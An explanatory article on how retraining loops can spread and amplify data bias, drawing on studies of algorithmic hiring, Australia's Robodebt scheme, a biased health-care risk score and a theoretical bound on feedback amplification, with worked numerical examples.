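# Why automated training loops can amplify data bias faster than manual decisions, and what slows or stops them

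## What is a training loop, and how does bias get into it?

A training loop is a cycle in which an organisation trains a statistical model on past records, uses the model to make decisions, and then trains it again on records that include the results of those decisions. Employers use such models to sort job applications, lenders to approve loans, police forces to choose where to patrol, and online platforms to choose what each user sees. One pass through the cycle, ending in an updated model, is a retraining round. (Programmers also use "training loop" for the small computation that repeats inside a single training run. The subject here is the larger cycle, which passes through the world outside the computer.)

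"Data bias" here means a systematic error in the records, such as when clerks mislabel or omit one group's cases more often than another's. A model trained on these records will usually reproduce the error, and if its decisions then shape the next batch of records, the error may grow. People who decide by hand also learn from flawed experience, so the question is whether the automated cycle makes a bias worse faster than people would, and what can slow it down.

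### One hiring system, from start to finish

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) simulated the whole cycle using a large American company's hiring records. The data covered 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs, sent between January 2016 and April 2019. The company never used their models, but the simulation followed the same steps as a live system.

The loop starts with past decisions. Recruiters read each résumé and turned down about 95% of applicants, and roughly one interview in ten led to a hire. Each application provided features, which are facts known before the decision (degrees, earlier jobs, a referral). Some applicants also had a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict.

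Somebody has to choose that label, and the choice affects what the model learns. A vendor can train the model on whether a recruiter granted an interview, in which case the model imitates recruiters. Or the vendor can train it on whether the company hired the applicant, and count everyone who never got an interview as a "no". Li and colleagues instead used only applicants who had an interview and predicted which of them the company would hire. This left much less training data, since only 2,617 of the 48,719 applicants from 2016 and 2017 had reached an interview.

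Training then means fitting a formula that links features to labels. For each new applicant, the formula gives a score, here the estimated chance that an interview would end in a hire. A cut-off or a fixed number of interview slots then determines which applicants are interviewed. The formula in this case was only modestly good at predicting hires. Given one interviewee the company hired and one it did not, the formula ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

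Interview outcomes then join the training data, and the model trains again. Li and colleagues repeated this step after every 100 applicants. In their replay, they could add only applicants whom the model picked and recruiters had actually interviewed, whereas a live system would add everyone it picked. Applicants whom the model passes over produce no outcome, a problem known as selective labels.

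Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the pool in the replay period, 9.4% of the people the recruiters interviewed, and 4.2% of the people the retrained model would have interviewed. The model's picks had a higher estimated chance of being hired than the recruiters' picks (32% against 10%) and included a larger share of women (41% against 34%). These figures compare the model with recruiters over the whole period, so they don't show whether the racial gap widened from one retraining round to the next. Li and colleagues also remark that firms commonly train a model once and then keep it, in which case there is no training loop.

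### Where the records go wrong

Unequal past decisions are the most obvious source of bias. HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024) describes an experiment in which economists sent 108 Fortune 500 companies 84,000 applications that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or a white applicant. If a company used "got an interview" from those years as its label, the model would learn the advantage of white-sounding names as part of the pattern, even without a column for race or sex. Amazon drew wide criticism for a screening model that marked down résumés containing the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team".

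Often the records don't include the thing that matters, so designers use a proxy for it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used health-care algorithm meant to find patients with high needs. Its designers used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care, and as a result it favoured white patients over Black ones.

Measured job performance can be a biased label, just as a recruiter's opinion can. Glover, Pallais and Pariente studied cashiers in a French grocery chain whose schedules assigned them to different managers roughly at random. Minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly when they worked under managers who showed bias on an implicit association test (a timed sorting task). Majority cashiers showed no such change. This was probably because the biased managers interacted less with minority staff, who then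 put in less effort. Even an accurate log of scanning speeds could therefore partly reflect the manager's influence. The two groups performed equally well on average, so an analyst who compared only averages would have missed this effect.

Bias can also get in through missing cases. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. About 45% of them came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them did worse at recognising a bridegroom, for example, in pictures from India or Pakistan. A representative sample doesn't entirely solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still supply few examples.

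Other labels are wrong. Some are typing errors, but a design choice can also produce wrong labels in large numbers. One such choice is to count every applicant who never had an interview as a failed hire, even though the company would have hired some of them if it had met them. Li and colleagues avoided this partly for that reason, and they cite research in which such labels led to more bias against racial minorities.

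It makes a great difference whether an error is random or systematic. If a clerk mistypes 2% of outcomes without regard to who the applicant is, the mistakes blur the pattern, and with enough records they mostly wash out. If managers rate one group half a point too low, every further record pushes the same way, and a larger dataset only makes the model more certain of the wrong answer. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that fails too often on women; she collects more pictures of women and it improves. The other has human ratings of job candidates, collects many more ratings of women, and sees no change, because the new ratings carry the same slant as the old. (There is an awkward case in between. Errors can be random in direction but larger for one group, and then the model serves that group worse.)

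Suresh and Guttag use "historical bias" for a different problem, in which accurate records describe a world that people may not want to reproduce. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate, but whether it should return 5% is a judgement that people can't make from the data alone.

### Copying, spreading and growing

A small invented example can separate three effects that people often conflate when they discuss biased models. Suppose one office gets 100 strong applicants a year from group A and 100 equally strong applicants from group B. Its manager interviews 50 from A and 40 from B. The gap in interview rates is 10 percentage points, and ten people in group B miss an interview they should have had.

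The company trains a model on this manager's records and uses it in the same office. If the model selects at the same rates as the manager, it has copied the bias, and ten people a year still miss an interview. The company then installs the model in nineteen more offices of the same size, where managers had treated both groups alike. The gap in each office is still 10 points, but 200 people a year now miss an interview across the twenty offices. The model was trained once and none of its results went back into it, so a model can copy and spread bias without feedback.

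Suppose the company retrains the model every year on the results of its own choices, and the gap widens by a fifth each time, from 10 points to 12 and then 14.4.

| Who decides | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 3 | Group B interviews lost in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original manager, one office | 10 points | 10 points | 10 |
| Fixed model, one office | 10 points | 10 points | 10 |
| Fixed model, twenty offices | 10 points | 10 points | 200 |
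| Retrained model, one office | 10 points | 14.4 points | about 14 |
| Retrained model, twenty offices | 10 points | 14.4 points | 288 |

With these numbers, spreading does far more harm than growth over the first three years. But the widening by a fifth is an assumption. Whether a real gap grows with retraining, and how quickly, depends on how the new records come about. The two effects are also easy to confuse from outside. A company that sees complaints rise from 10 to 200 may conclude that its model is getting worse, when the same model is just being used more widely. Telling the two effects apart requires tracking the gap itself.

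"Bias amplification" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a model's output is more skewed than its training data after one round of training, as when records with a 10-point gap produce a model with a 15-point gap. It can also mean that the skew increases from one retraining round to the next. Only growth across rounds requires a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect its own later inputs.

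### Five places where a decision can feed back

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by which part of the decision-making process the decision affects. The paper describes that process as a chain. A person has certain real characteristics, and the organisation measures some of them as features. A model uses these to make a prediction, and a decision follows. Later the organisation observes an outcome, which may be added to the training data. The decision can affect five parts of this chain, and each resulting loop can affect a particular kind of bias. The names of the biases come from Suresh and Guttag: representation bias for missing or scarce cases, measurement bias for poor stand-ins, and historical bias as described above.

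| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that understands them badly | Representation |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The measured facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
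| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A hiring model gets skill records only for people the firm hired | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that later serves as a label | A high interest rate makes the borrower likelier to default | Measurement |

The hiring cycle described earlier contains the machine learning (ML) model loop. According to Pagan and colleagues, this loop exists only if the model's decisions affect which new cases join the training data. The danger comes from that dependence, which retraining alone doesn't create, however often the organisation does it. A single lending system can contain all five loops.

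Feedback does not always make a bias worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and switched on one feedback loop at a time. With the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the recommended item shrank from 504 users to 89 and then stayed at that size. The feature loop instead reduced bias. The system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with random noise added for everyone, and new data on what users clicked gradually removed the underestimate and reduced the noise. With the ML model loop, the prediction error eventually vanished for both groups, but much later for the less interested one, because the model seldom showed its members the item and so collected little data on their responses.

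These are toy models with assumptions chosen to show each loop at work, so their numbers provide little evidence about real platforms. They do show that a feedback loop doesn't necessarily make bias keep growing. In several of the simulations, the system changed for a while and then settled, sometimes in a biased state and sometimes in an unbiased one.

### What counts as a manual process

A manual process here means people deciding case by case, under rules and habits that change through training, appeals and staff turnover. Their decisions are rarely uniform. In the company that Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, even after adjustment for job type, level and location. Some decisions are also partly manual and partly automated, as when a recruiter reads résumés in the order that a model ranked them.

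Manual processes also have feedback loops, including one in hiring that is similar to the ML model loop. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models employers who are unsure how productive one group of workers is and find out only by hiring them. An employer who has a good first experience hires more workers from the group, learns more, and so corrects any overestimate of their productivity. After a bad first experience, the employer hires fewer and learns less, so an underestimate persists.

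Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, found this pattern in the records of a large American retailer with more than 27,000 hiring managers. They counted a new hire who soon left as a bad experience and one who stayed unusually long as a good one. Bad experiences with Black workers, particularly early in a manager's career, lastingly reduced that manager's hiring of Black workers. They estimate that managers' first experiences alone cut later hiring of Black workers by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the company. But managers did not seem to react to the experiences of other managers in the same store.

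## Why can one automated system spread an error to more people, and sooner, than many human decision-makers?

A shop manager who has drawn a false conclusion about Black workers, as some did in Benson and Lepage's data, can act on it only when hiring for that shop, while a model that has learned the same falsehood applies it wherever the company installs it. Three properties explain most of the difference. Volume is the number of cases a single rule decides. Consistency means the rule makes the same error every time the same kind of case comes up. Cycle time is how long a change in the rule takes to reach everyone it covers.

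Human organisations also have all three properties to a degree. A bank can send a bad lending policy to every branch, but the staff need time to learn it and will apply it unevenly, and each of them can handle only a limited number of loans a day.

### From 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 notices a week

Australia's Robodebt scheme gives an unusually clear view of volume and cycle time, because the same department applied much the same rule first by hand and then by computer. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare benefits that it had overpaid. Since 2004 it had compared the earnings that claimants declared with the earnings that employers reported to the tax office, which produced roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so, and they could require employers to supply pay records. The department lacked the resources to look into the rest,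 according to Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. (Glenn was then Australia's acting Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies.)

The department used the new system to send the letters automatically and ask claimants to confirm or correct their past earnings online. It stopped asking employers for records. If a claimant didn't reply or left gaps, the system divided the tax office's earnings total for the period of employment evenly across the fortnights in that period.

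Suppose a casual worker earned A$13,000 in a year, all in 13 fortnights, and received a benefit in the other 13, when she had no work. Averaging assigns A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights. She then appears to have earned money in the fortnights when she truthfully declared none, so she appears to owe back some of her benefit. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people outside standard full-time work. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Glenn found that averaging favoured some claimants and overstated the debts of others.

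The department introduced the scheme in stages, which helps separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of automating it. Under the old process, staff investigated just under 400 cases a week. From July 2015 they applied the new rule by hand and handled 100,000 cases in about a year, or roughly 1,900 a week. The department trialled the software on 1,000 cases in July 2016 and began the full rollout that September. By the weeks before Christmas, the software was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

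These figures are only roughly comparable, because sending a notice takes less work than finishing an investigation. Still, they suggest that the department raised its weekly caseload about fivefold before the software arrived, probably in large part because staff no longer had to follow up with employers. Automation then raised it by about another factor of ten.

A system that handles more cases can harm more people even if its error rate stays the same. About a fifth of the people the department contacted owed nothing, and Glenn found that the share had been similar under the manual process. The department expected to make 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. At the old error rate, the number of people contacted who owed nothing would rise from about 4,000 a year to about 157,000. Under the manual process, the department's limited capacity had in effect protected the other 280,000 mismatches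 from investigation.

Small design mistakes spread the same way. The first letters left out the compliance team's phone number. Because the letters shared a template, the omission affected recipients across the country, and many waited a long time on general enquiry lines whose staff often didn't understand the system.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. In a later statement, the Prime Minister of Australia put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

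Robodebt used a fixed rule that did not learn from its results. The department revised the system several times, and Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists four successive names for it, but no disputed or cancelled debt automatically changed how the averaging worked. An error can therefore reach hundreds of thousands of people within a few years without a training loop. In a system that does retrain, a short cycle time also allows more retraining rounds in a year.

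### Noise cancels and shared bias doesn't

Consistency concerns how errors line up across decisions, and it can do harm even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose an applicant deserves a score of q, and reviewer i gives

score_i = q + b + e_i

where b is a bias that all the reviewers share and e_i is this reviewer's own random error, or noise. If n reviewers score the applicant independently and someone averages the scores, the typical size of the random part falls from σ to σ/√n. The shared part stays at b, like a systematic error in a large dataset. With b at −5 points and σ at 10, the average of 25 reviewers has a random error of about 2 points and is still 5 points too low. Twenty-five copies of one model don't even reduce the noise, because every copy makes the same random error.

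Employers rarely average their scores, but separate reviewers still help applicants because someone rejected by one employer can apply to another. An applicant who is rejected because of noise, such as the difference between Li and colleagues' strict and lenient recruiters, can apply again and may get a more lenient recruiter.

Say that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.03%. If all five use one model with the same cut-off, it is 20%. For 100,000 good applicants who each apply to all five:

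| Wrong rejections per applicant | Five independent employers | Five employers using one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,768 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 40,960 | 0 |
| 2 | 20,480 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 0 |
| 4 | 640 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 20,000 |
| Total wrong rejections | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The shared model makes no more errors than the independent employers do, and more than twice as many applicants are unaffected by errors. But all of its errors fall on the same 20,000 people. Whether this is worse depends on how the harm grows as one person loses more chances. For someone who needs one job, losing all five chances is far more than five times as bad as losing one.

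People who share a prejudice can also concentrate their errors on the same applicants. Suppose half of the good applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and each of the five employers wrongly rejects 10% of A and 30% of B. The average is still 20%. Even if the employers' decisions are otherwise independent, an applicant from B is 243 times as likely as one from A to be rejected everywhere (0.243% against 0.001%). Rejection everywhere is still far rarer than the 20% under a single model, because random variation in each employer's decisions gives applicants from B some chance.

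Real labour markets lie somewhere in between. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that hiring managers at different companies often agreed even before they used algorithms. The paper hypothesises that when companies build their systems from shared components, they agree more often and more people are rejected everywhere. When many organisations rely on the same model or supplier, this is usually called algorithmic monoculture.

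*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a candidate rejected by one firm must be rejected by every firm that uses the same algorithm. If each firm has one vacancy and takes the top-ranked candidate still available, the first firm hires the winner and the second hires the runner-up, even though their rankings are identical. This argument works for firms that fill a fixed number of places in turn. It doesn't apply where the model uses a pass mark, because a candidate who falls below the mark at one firm falls below it at all of them, whoever else has left the pool.

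### One supplier and 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined a system with a pass mark, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to tell at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5 and does not recommend the rest. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

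The employers used hundreds of models, only 42 of which served more than one company, though pymetrics had built them all in the same way and largely from the same games. But pymetrics also reuses each person's game results for 330 days. If somebody plays badly one evening because of a headache, the results affect every application they make through pymetrics over the next eleven months instead of just one, so a random error acts like a consistent one.

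The researchers first looked for racial disparities, using a rule of thumb from American employment law. The rule flags a selection process if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

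When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all the applications that Black applicants sent. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If those positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains how pooling positions can hide these disparities. A tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, and the two patterns would cancel out in the average.

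These disparities arose even though the games contain no names or résumés and pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from each model. Stanford HAI also states that the tools "increase racial bias", but the data don't establish an increase. The researchers had no record of how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants, so they can't tell whether the disparity they found was larger or smaller than the one it replaced.

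They then counted the people whom the models rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten, though only 522 people sent exactly ten applications, so this is about 20 people. To judge whether such numbers are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would happen if each position kept its own rejection rate but decided independently of the others. For every number of applications, more people failed everywhere than this baseline predicts. A rough calculation gives an idea of the gap. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would fail at four positions out of four, and about 0.02% at ten out of ten. (The researchers' baseline allows for stricter and more lenient positions, so its values will differ somewhat.)

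For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at the experiment that HR Brew describes, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent made-up applications to large American firms. The independence baseline fitted its results well. For example, it predicted that 43.8% of fictional applicants with three applications would hear from nobody, and the actual share was 41.6%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single supplier.

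That conclusion needs some caution. Kline, Rose and Walters designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent recruiters would presumably reject some of the same weak ones too. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of ability, so some unknown part of the extra agreement may be justified.

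The models also didn't shut anyone out completely. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. All 939 people with full results passed at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, applicants applied only to positions linked to their real choices by other people's applications. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. The average person in the data sent 1.24 applications.

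Bommasani and colleagues studied one supplier with an unusual method, and they don't know what employers did with its recommendations. The people a model recommends may become the current employees on whom pymetrics trains the next model, which could create a loop. But the researchers didn't compare any model before and after retraining, so their results are evidence about volume and consistency and don't show whether errors grow with retraining.

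### One label in many health systems

Suppliers with different models can also make the same error if they all train their models to predict the same wrong thing. The best-known case is the health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's predictions for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

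The hospital ran a programme of extra care, such as time with dedicated nurses, for patients with complex needs. Each year the algorithm used insurance claims to estimate each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose estimated costs were in the top 3% for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

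The score predicted cost about equally well for the two groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally sick, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

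Doctors had the final say on most patients and could have corrected for this, but they did so only slightly. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those predicted to have the most chronic illness.

The study cites industry estimates that tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. That figure is for the whole class of products, while Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias in one product at one hospital. They had reason to expect the same bias elsewhere, because when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that switched suppliers could easily have bought another product with the same error.

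The records show that this hospital used the score for three years, and the algorithm was still in use across the country when the paper came out in October 2019, so the error probably lasted at least six years. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't track the gap from one year to the next, so it is unknown whether the error grew. The programme increased spending on some kinds of care, such as primary care and help at home, so enrolled patients may have cost more and scored higher the next year, which would be a feedback loop.

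### Finding and fixing a consistent error

Consistency also helps whoever wants to find an error. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, investigators can question it as often as they like. The rerun at pymetrics produced about 465,000 decisions, nearly all of them on applications that nobody had ever sent. No one could ask hundreds of hiring managers to do that, or trust them to answer as they would have on the day. (How people and models compare on the same task is a separate question, which experiments can test directly.)

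An automated system's errors can also be corrected centrally. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in the health score to its label, then trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. A supplier that changed the label would change the scores at every client's next update, whereas a hospital that relied on doctors' judgement would have to persuade each doctor separately.

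These advantages are real, but all three systems had already passed some kind of check. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers, which pooled all positions, had found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Anyone who tested the health score against later costs would have called it fair. In April 2017 Glenn was satisfied that Robodebt's debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that the averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with social security law. Being able to repeat a test helps little unless someone picks the right groups and the right measure.

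Testing also requires access to a system or its data. Bommasani and colleagues used data that pymetrics supplied voluntarily, and they worry that their findings will discourage other suppliers from sharing theirs. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government open the rules and algorithms behind its automated decisions to independent experts and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

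An organisation that can fix an error quickly may still not do so. Robodebt originally added a 10% recovery fee automatically in many cases. After Glenn's office objected, the department stopped adding it automatically for people who replied to its letters. It had made this change by April 2017, about seven months into the full rollout. The department could have switched off income averaging as easily, and averaging had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But it kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, more than four years after the first pilot. In 2020 the government reduced every debt that involved averaging to zero, a correction as broad as the error, but a hospital can't go back and give a patient the nurse's help they went without in 2014.

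## How does a small skew grow with each round of retraining?

Amplification in a single step can lead to growth across rounds because the skew that training adds to a model's output can enter the next dataset.

### From two-thirds to everyone

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) uses the example of photographs of women who work in health care. Each woman is a nurse or a doctor, but the pictures don't show which, and people have labelled two-thirds of the pictures "nurse". A model that has learned this perfectly gives every new picture a two-thirds chance of showing a nurse. Its designer must still decide how to turn that chance into a label.

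With top-choice prediction, the model always outputs the most likely answer, so it labels every picture "nurse" and the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 100% in one step. With sampling, the model picks each answer at random according to its probability, so it labels about two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" and keeps the ratio.

Designers have a good reason to prefer the top choice: it makes fewer mistakes. Here it is right 67% of the time, while sampling is right 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). Anyone who judges the two methods by accuracy alone will pick the one that removes the doctors. Cut-offs work the same way. The pymetrics models recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99.

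The jump comes from the model's uncertainty about each woman's job. If every woman wore a legible name badge, the top choice would always be correct and the share labeled nurses would stay at two-thirds. If half of them wore one, the model would label those women correctly and call all the others nurses, raising the share to about 83%.

### When does training alone amplify a skew?

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known measurement of this one-step amplification. They trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking, but the model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of new cooking pictures.

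The increase for cooking was unusually large. Across 212 activities, the average increase was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any increase. Activities that were already lopsided tended to shift more, with an average increase of about 7 points where one sex made up more than 70% of the people in the training pictures.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested when this happens, using datasets whose bias the researchers could control. They split pictures into two groups, inverted and normal, and made inverted pictures more common in one class of objects than in the other. Inversion is easy to spot, and early in training the models relied on it heavily instead of learning to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped group and class, so that the group was harder to recognise, early training reduced the bias.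 Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. That may well apply to photographs of people at work, where sex is often more obvious than occupation.

Hall and colleagues also found that amplification depended on design choices such as model size and the amount of training data. Models that were too small amplified bias because they could learn only the easy cue. Very large models amplified it too, probably because the cue made their predictions more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. The most accurate setting did not have the least amplification, so a team that tunes only for accuracy may miss the setting that does.

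Some mathematical theory helps explain these results. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows how standard training can first produce a model that has learned little beyond the majority's traits, and how much longer training must then run for the model to learn the minority's. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines amplification by errors instead of output shares. Amplification occurs when one model trained on two groups has a larger gap in error between them than two separate models would have. This can happen even if the groups are the same size, and it depends on model size, training length and label noise, among other things.

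It is easy to overstate how much a model amplifies bias in a single round of training. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with its training pictures for 62 occupations. The gender skew was on average 12.57 points larger in the generated pictures, but much of that difference came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. Captions tend to mention sex when it is unusual for the job, as in "female mechanic", while the study's prompts never mentioned it. For engineers, women made up 25% of all the training pictures, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention sex, the same share as in the generated pictures. Limiting the comparison to training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and left out sex reduced the average amplification to 4.35 points.

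Image generators don't always keep the training ratio, even though they work by sampling. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a basic model nearly matched the proportions in its training data, while deeper versions exaggerated them. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that the number of steps a finished model takes to generate a picture can reduce or amplify a bias, with no change to the training. Designers also can't simply adjust the data to get the output they want. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that women's share of a profession in the training pictures won't necessarily match their share in the output, and that no training method yet achieves this match.

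### People and a model label the same dataset

Now suppose the model's labels go back into the data. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a photo-sharing site where some users tag their own pictures and others let a model do it. The developer later collects all the pictures and tags and trains a new model on them.

In each retraining round, the dataset gains m records labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and loses none. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the whole dataset, and this model labels the next k records.

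The other quantity in the theory is the calibration error, δ, which is the gap between how often an answer appears in the training data and how often the trained model outputs it. If 60% of the training labels are "nurse" and the model outputs "nurse" 65% of the time, the calibration error is 5 points. Statisticians also use the term for a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and Taori and Hashimoto call δ "faithfulness error" in the 2023 version of their paper.

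Taori and Hashimoto proved that, however many rounds take place,

amplification ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

where amplification is the difference between the model's output and the labels people would have given, averaged over possible runs. The fraction (m + k)/m is 1 divided by the human share of the new labels. If people supply half of them, the limit is twice the calibration error. If they supply a fifth, it is five times the error, and if they supply 1%, it is a hundred times.

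The idea of the proof is to follow what each kind of record does to the average. Let b be the amount by which the training data already exceed the human share. The model trained on these data exceeds it by at most b + δ. In the next dataset, which has n records in total, the old records have an excess of b, the m human records have none, and the k model-labelled records have up to b + δ. The new excess is therefore at most

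b + (kδ − mb)/n

The model's errors add kδ/n, and the human labels remove mb/n. At first b is zero, so the human labels remove nothing and the skew grows. They remove more as b increases, until the two effects balance at b = kδ/m. The excess in the data can't go past that point. The model's output can be higher than the data by one more δ, for a total of (k/m + 1) × δ, or (m + k)/m × δ.

This holds only if the mix of pictures stays the same whatever the model does, people keep labelling in the same way, and the balance between human and model labels stays constant. The calibration error must also not rise as the dataset grows, and δ must cover the error at every level of skew the data might reach, not just the initial one.

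The theory also uses people's labels as its baseline. If people label too many women as nurses, a loop can satisfy the bound while repeating that mistake indefinitely.

### A worked example

In the simplest case, each round trains on a fresh dataset and discards the old one. Suppose people label 60% of cases "nurse", which is the true share, and every model outputs "nurse" 5 percentage points more often than it appears in its training data.

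The first dataset has only human labels, so its share is 60% and the first model's output is 65%. If people supply 20% of the labels in the next dataset and the model supplies the rest, the share becomes

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 65 = 64%

The second model outputs 69%, so the share in the next dataset is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 69 = 67.2%. The share in the dataset after that is 69.8%.

| Retraining rounds completed | Training share, 20% human labels | Training share, 50% human labels | Training share, no human labels |
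|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 62.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 63.8% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 64.4% | 75% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 64.8% | 85% |
| 10 | 77.9% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Eventually | 80% | 65% | 100% |

With 20% human labels, the training share tends to 80% and the output to 85%, which is 25 points above the true share and matches the limit from the formula (5 × 5 points). With 50% human labels, the output tends to 70%. With no human labels, nothing corrects the share, so it rises by 5 points every round until all the labels are "nurse".

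Growth slows when humans supply some of the labels. If they supply 20%, the share rises by 4 points in the first round, then by 3.2 and then by about 2.6. In the invented hiring example, by contrast, the gap widened by a fifth every year, so each increase was larger than the last. A team watching a loop with some human labels will overestimate the damage if it assumes that the first increase will repeat forever. It may also see the increases shrink and conclude that the problem is going away, when the skew is still growing and won't reverse.

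The constant 5-point error simplifies the arithmetic. If the model can't tell the pictures apart and always picks the most likely label, the first model trained on data that are 60% "nurse" outputs "nurse" 100% of the time, an error of 40 points. With 20% human labels, the next dataset is 92% "nurse" (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100), and the error stays at 8 points from then on. Feedback can't raise the output any further, but it can make the output harder to change. If the true share of nurses later falls to 40%, a model trained only on new human labels would switch to "doctor". But if the old model supplies 80% of the labels, the new training data are 88% "nurse" (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 100), and the new model still labels everyone "nurse".

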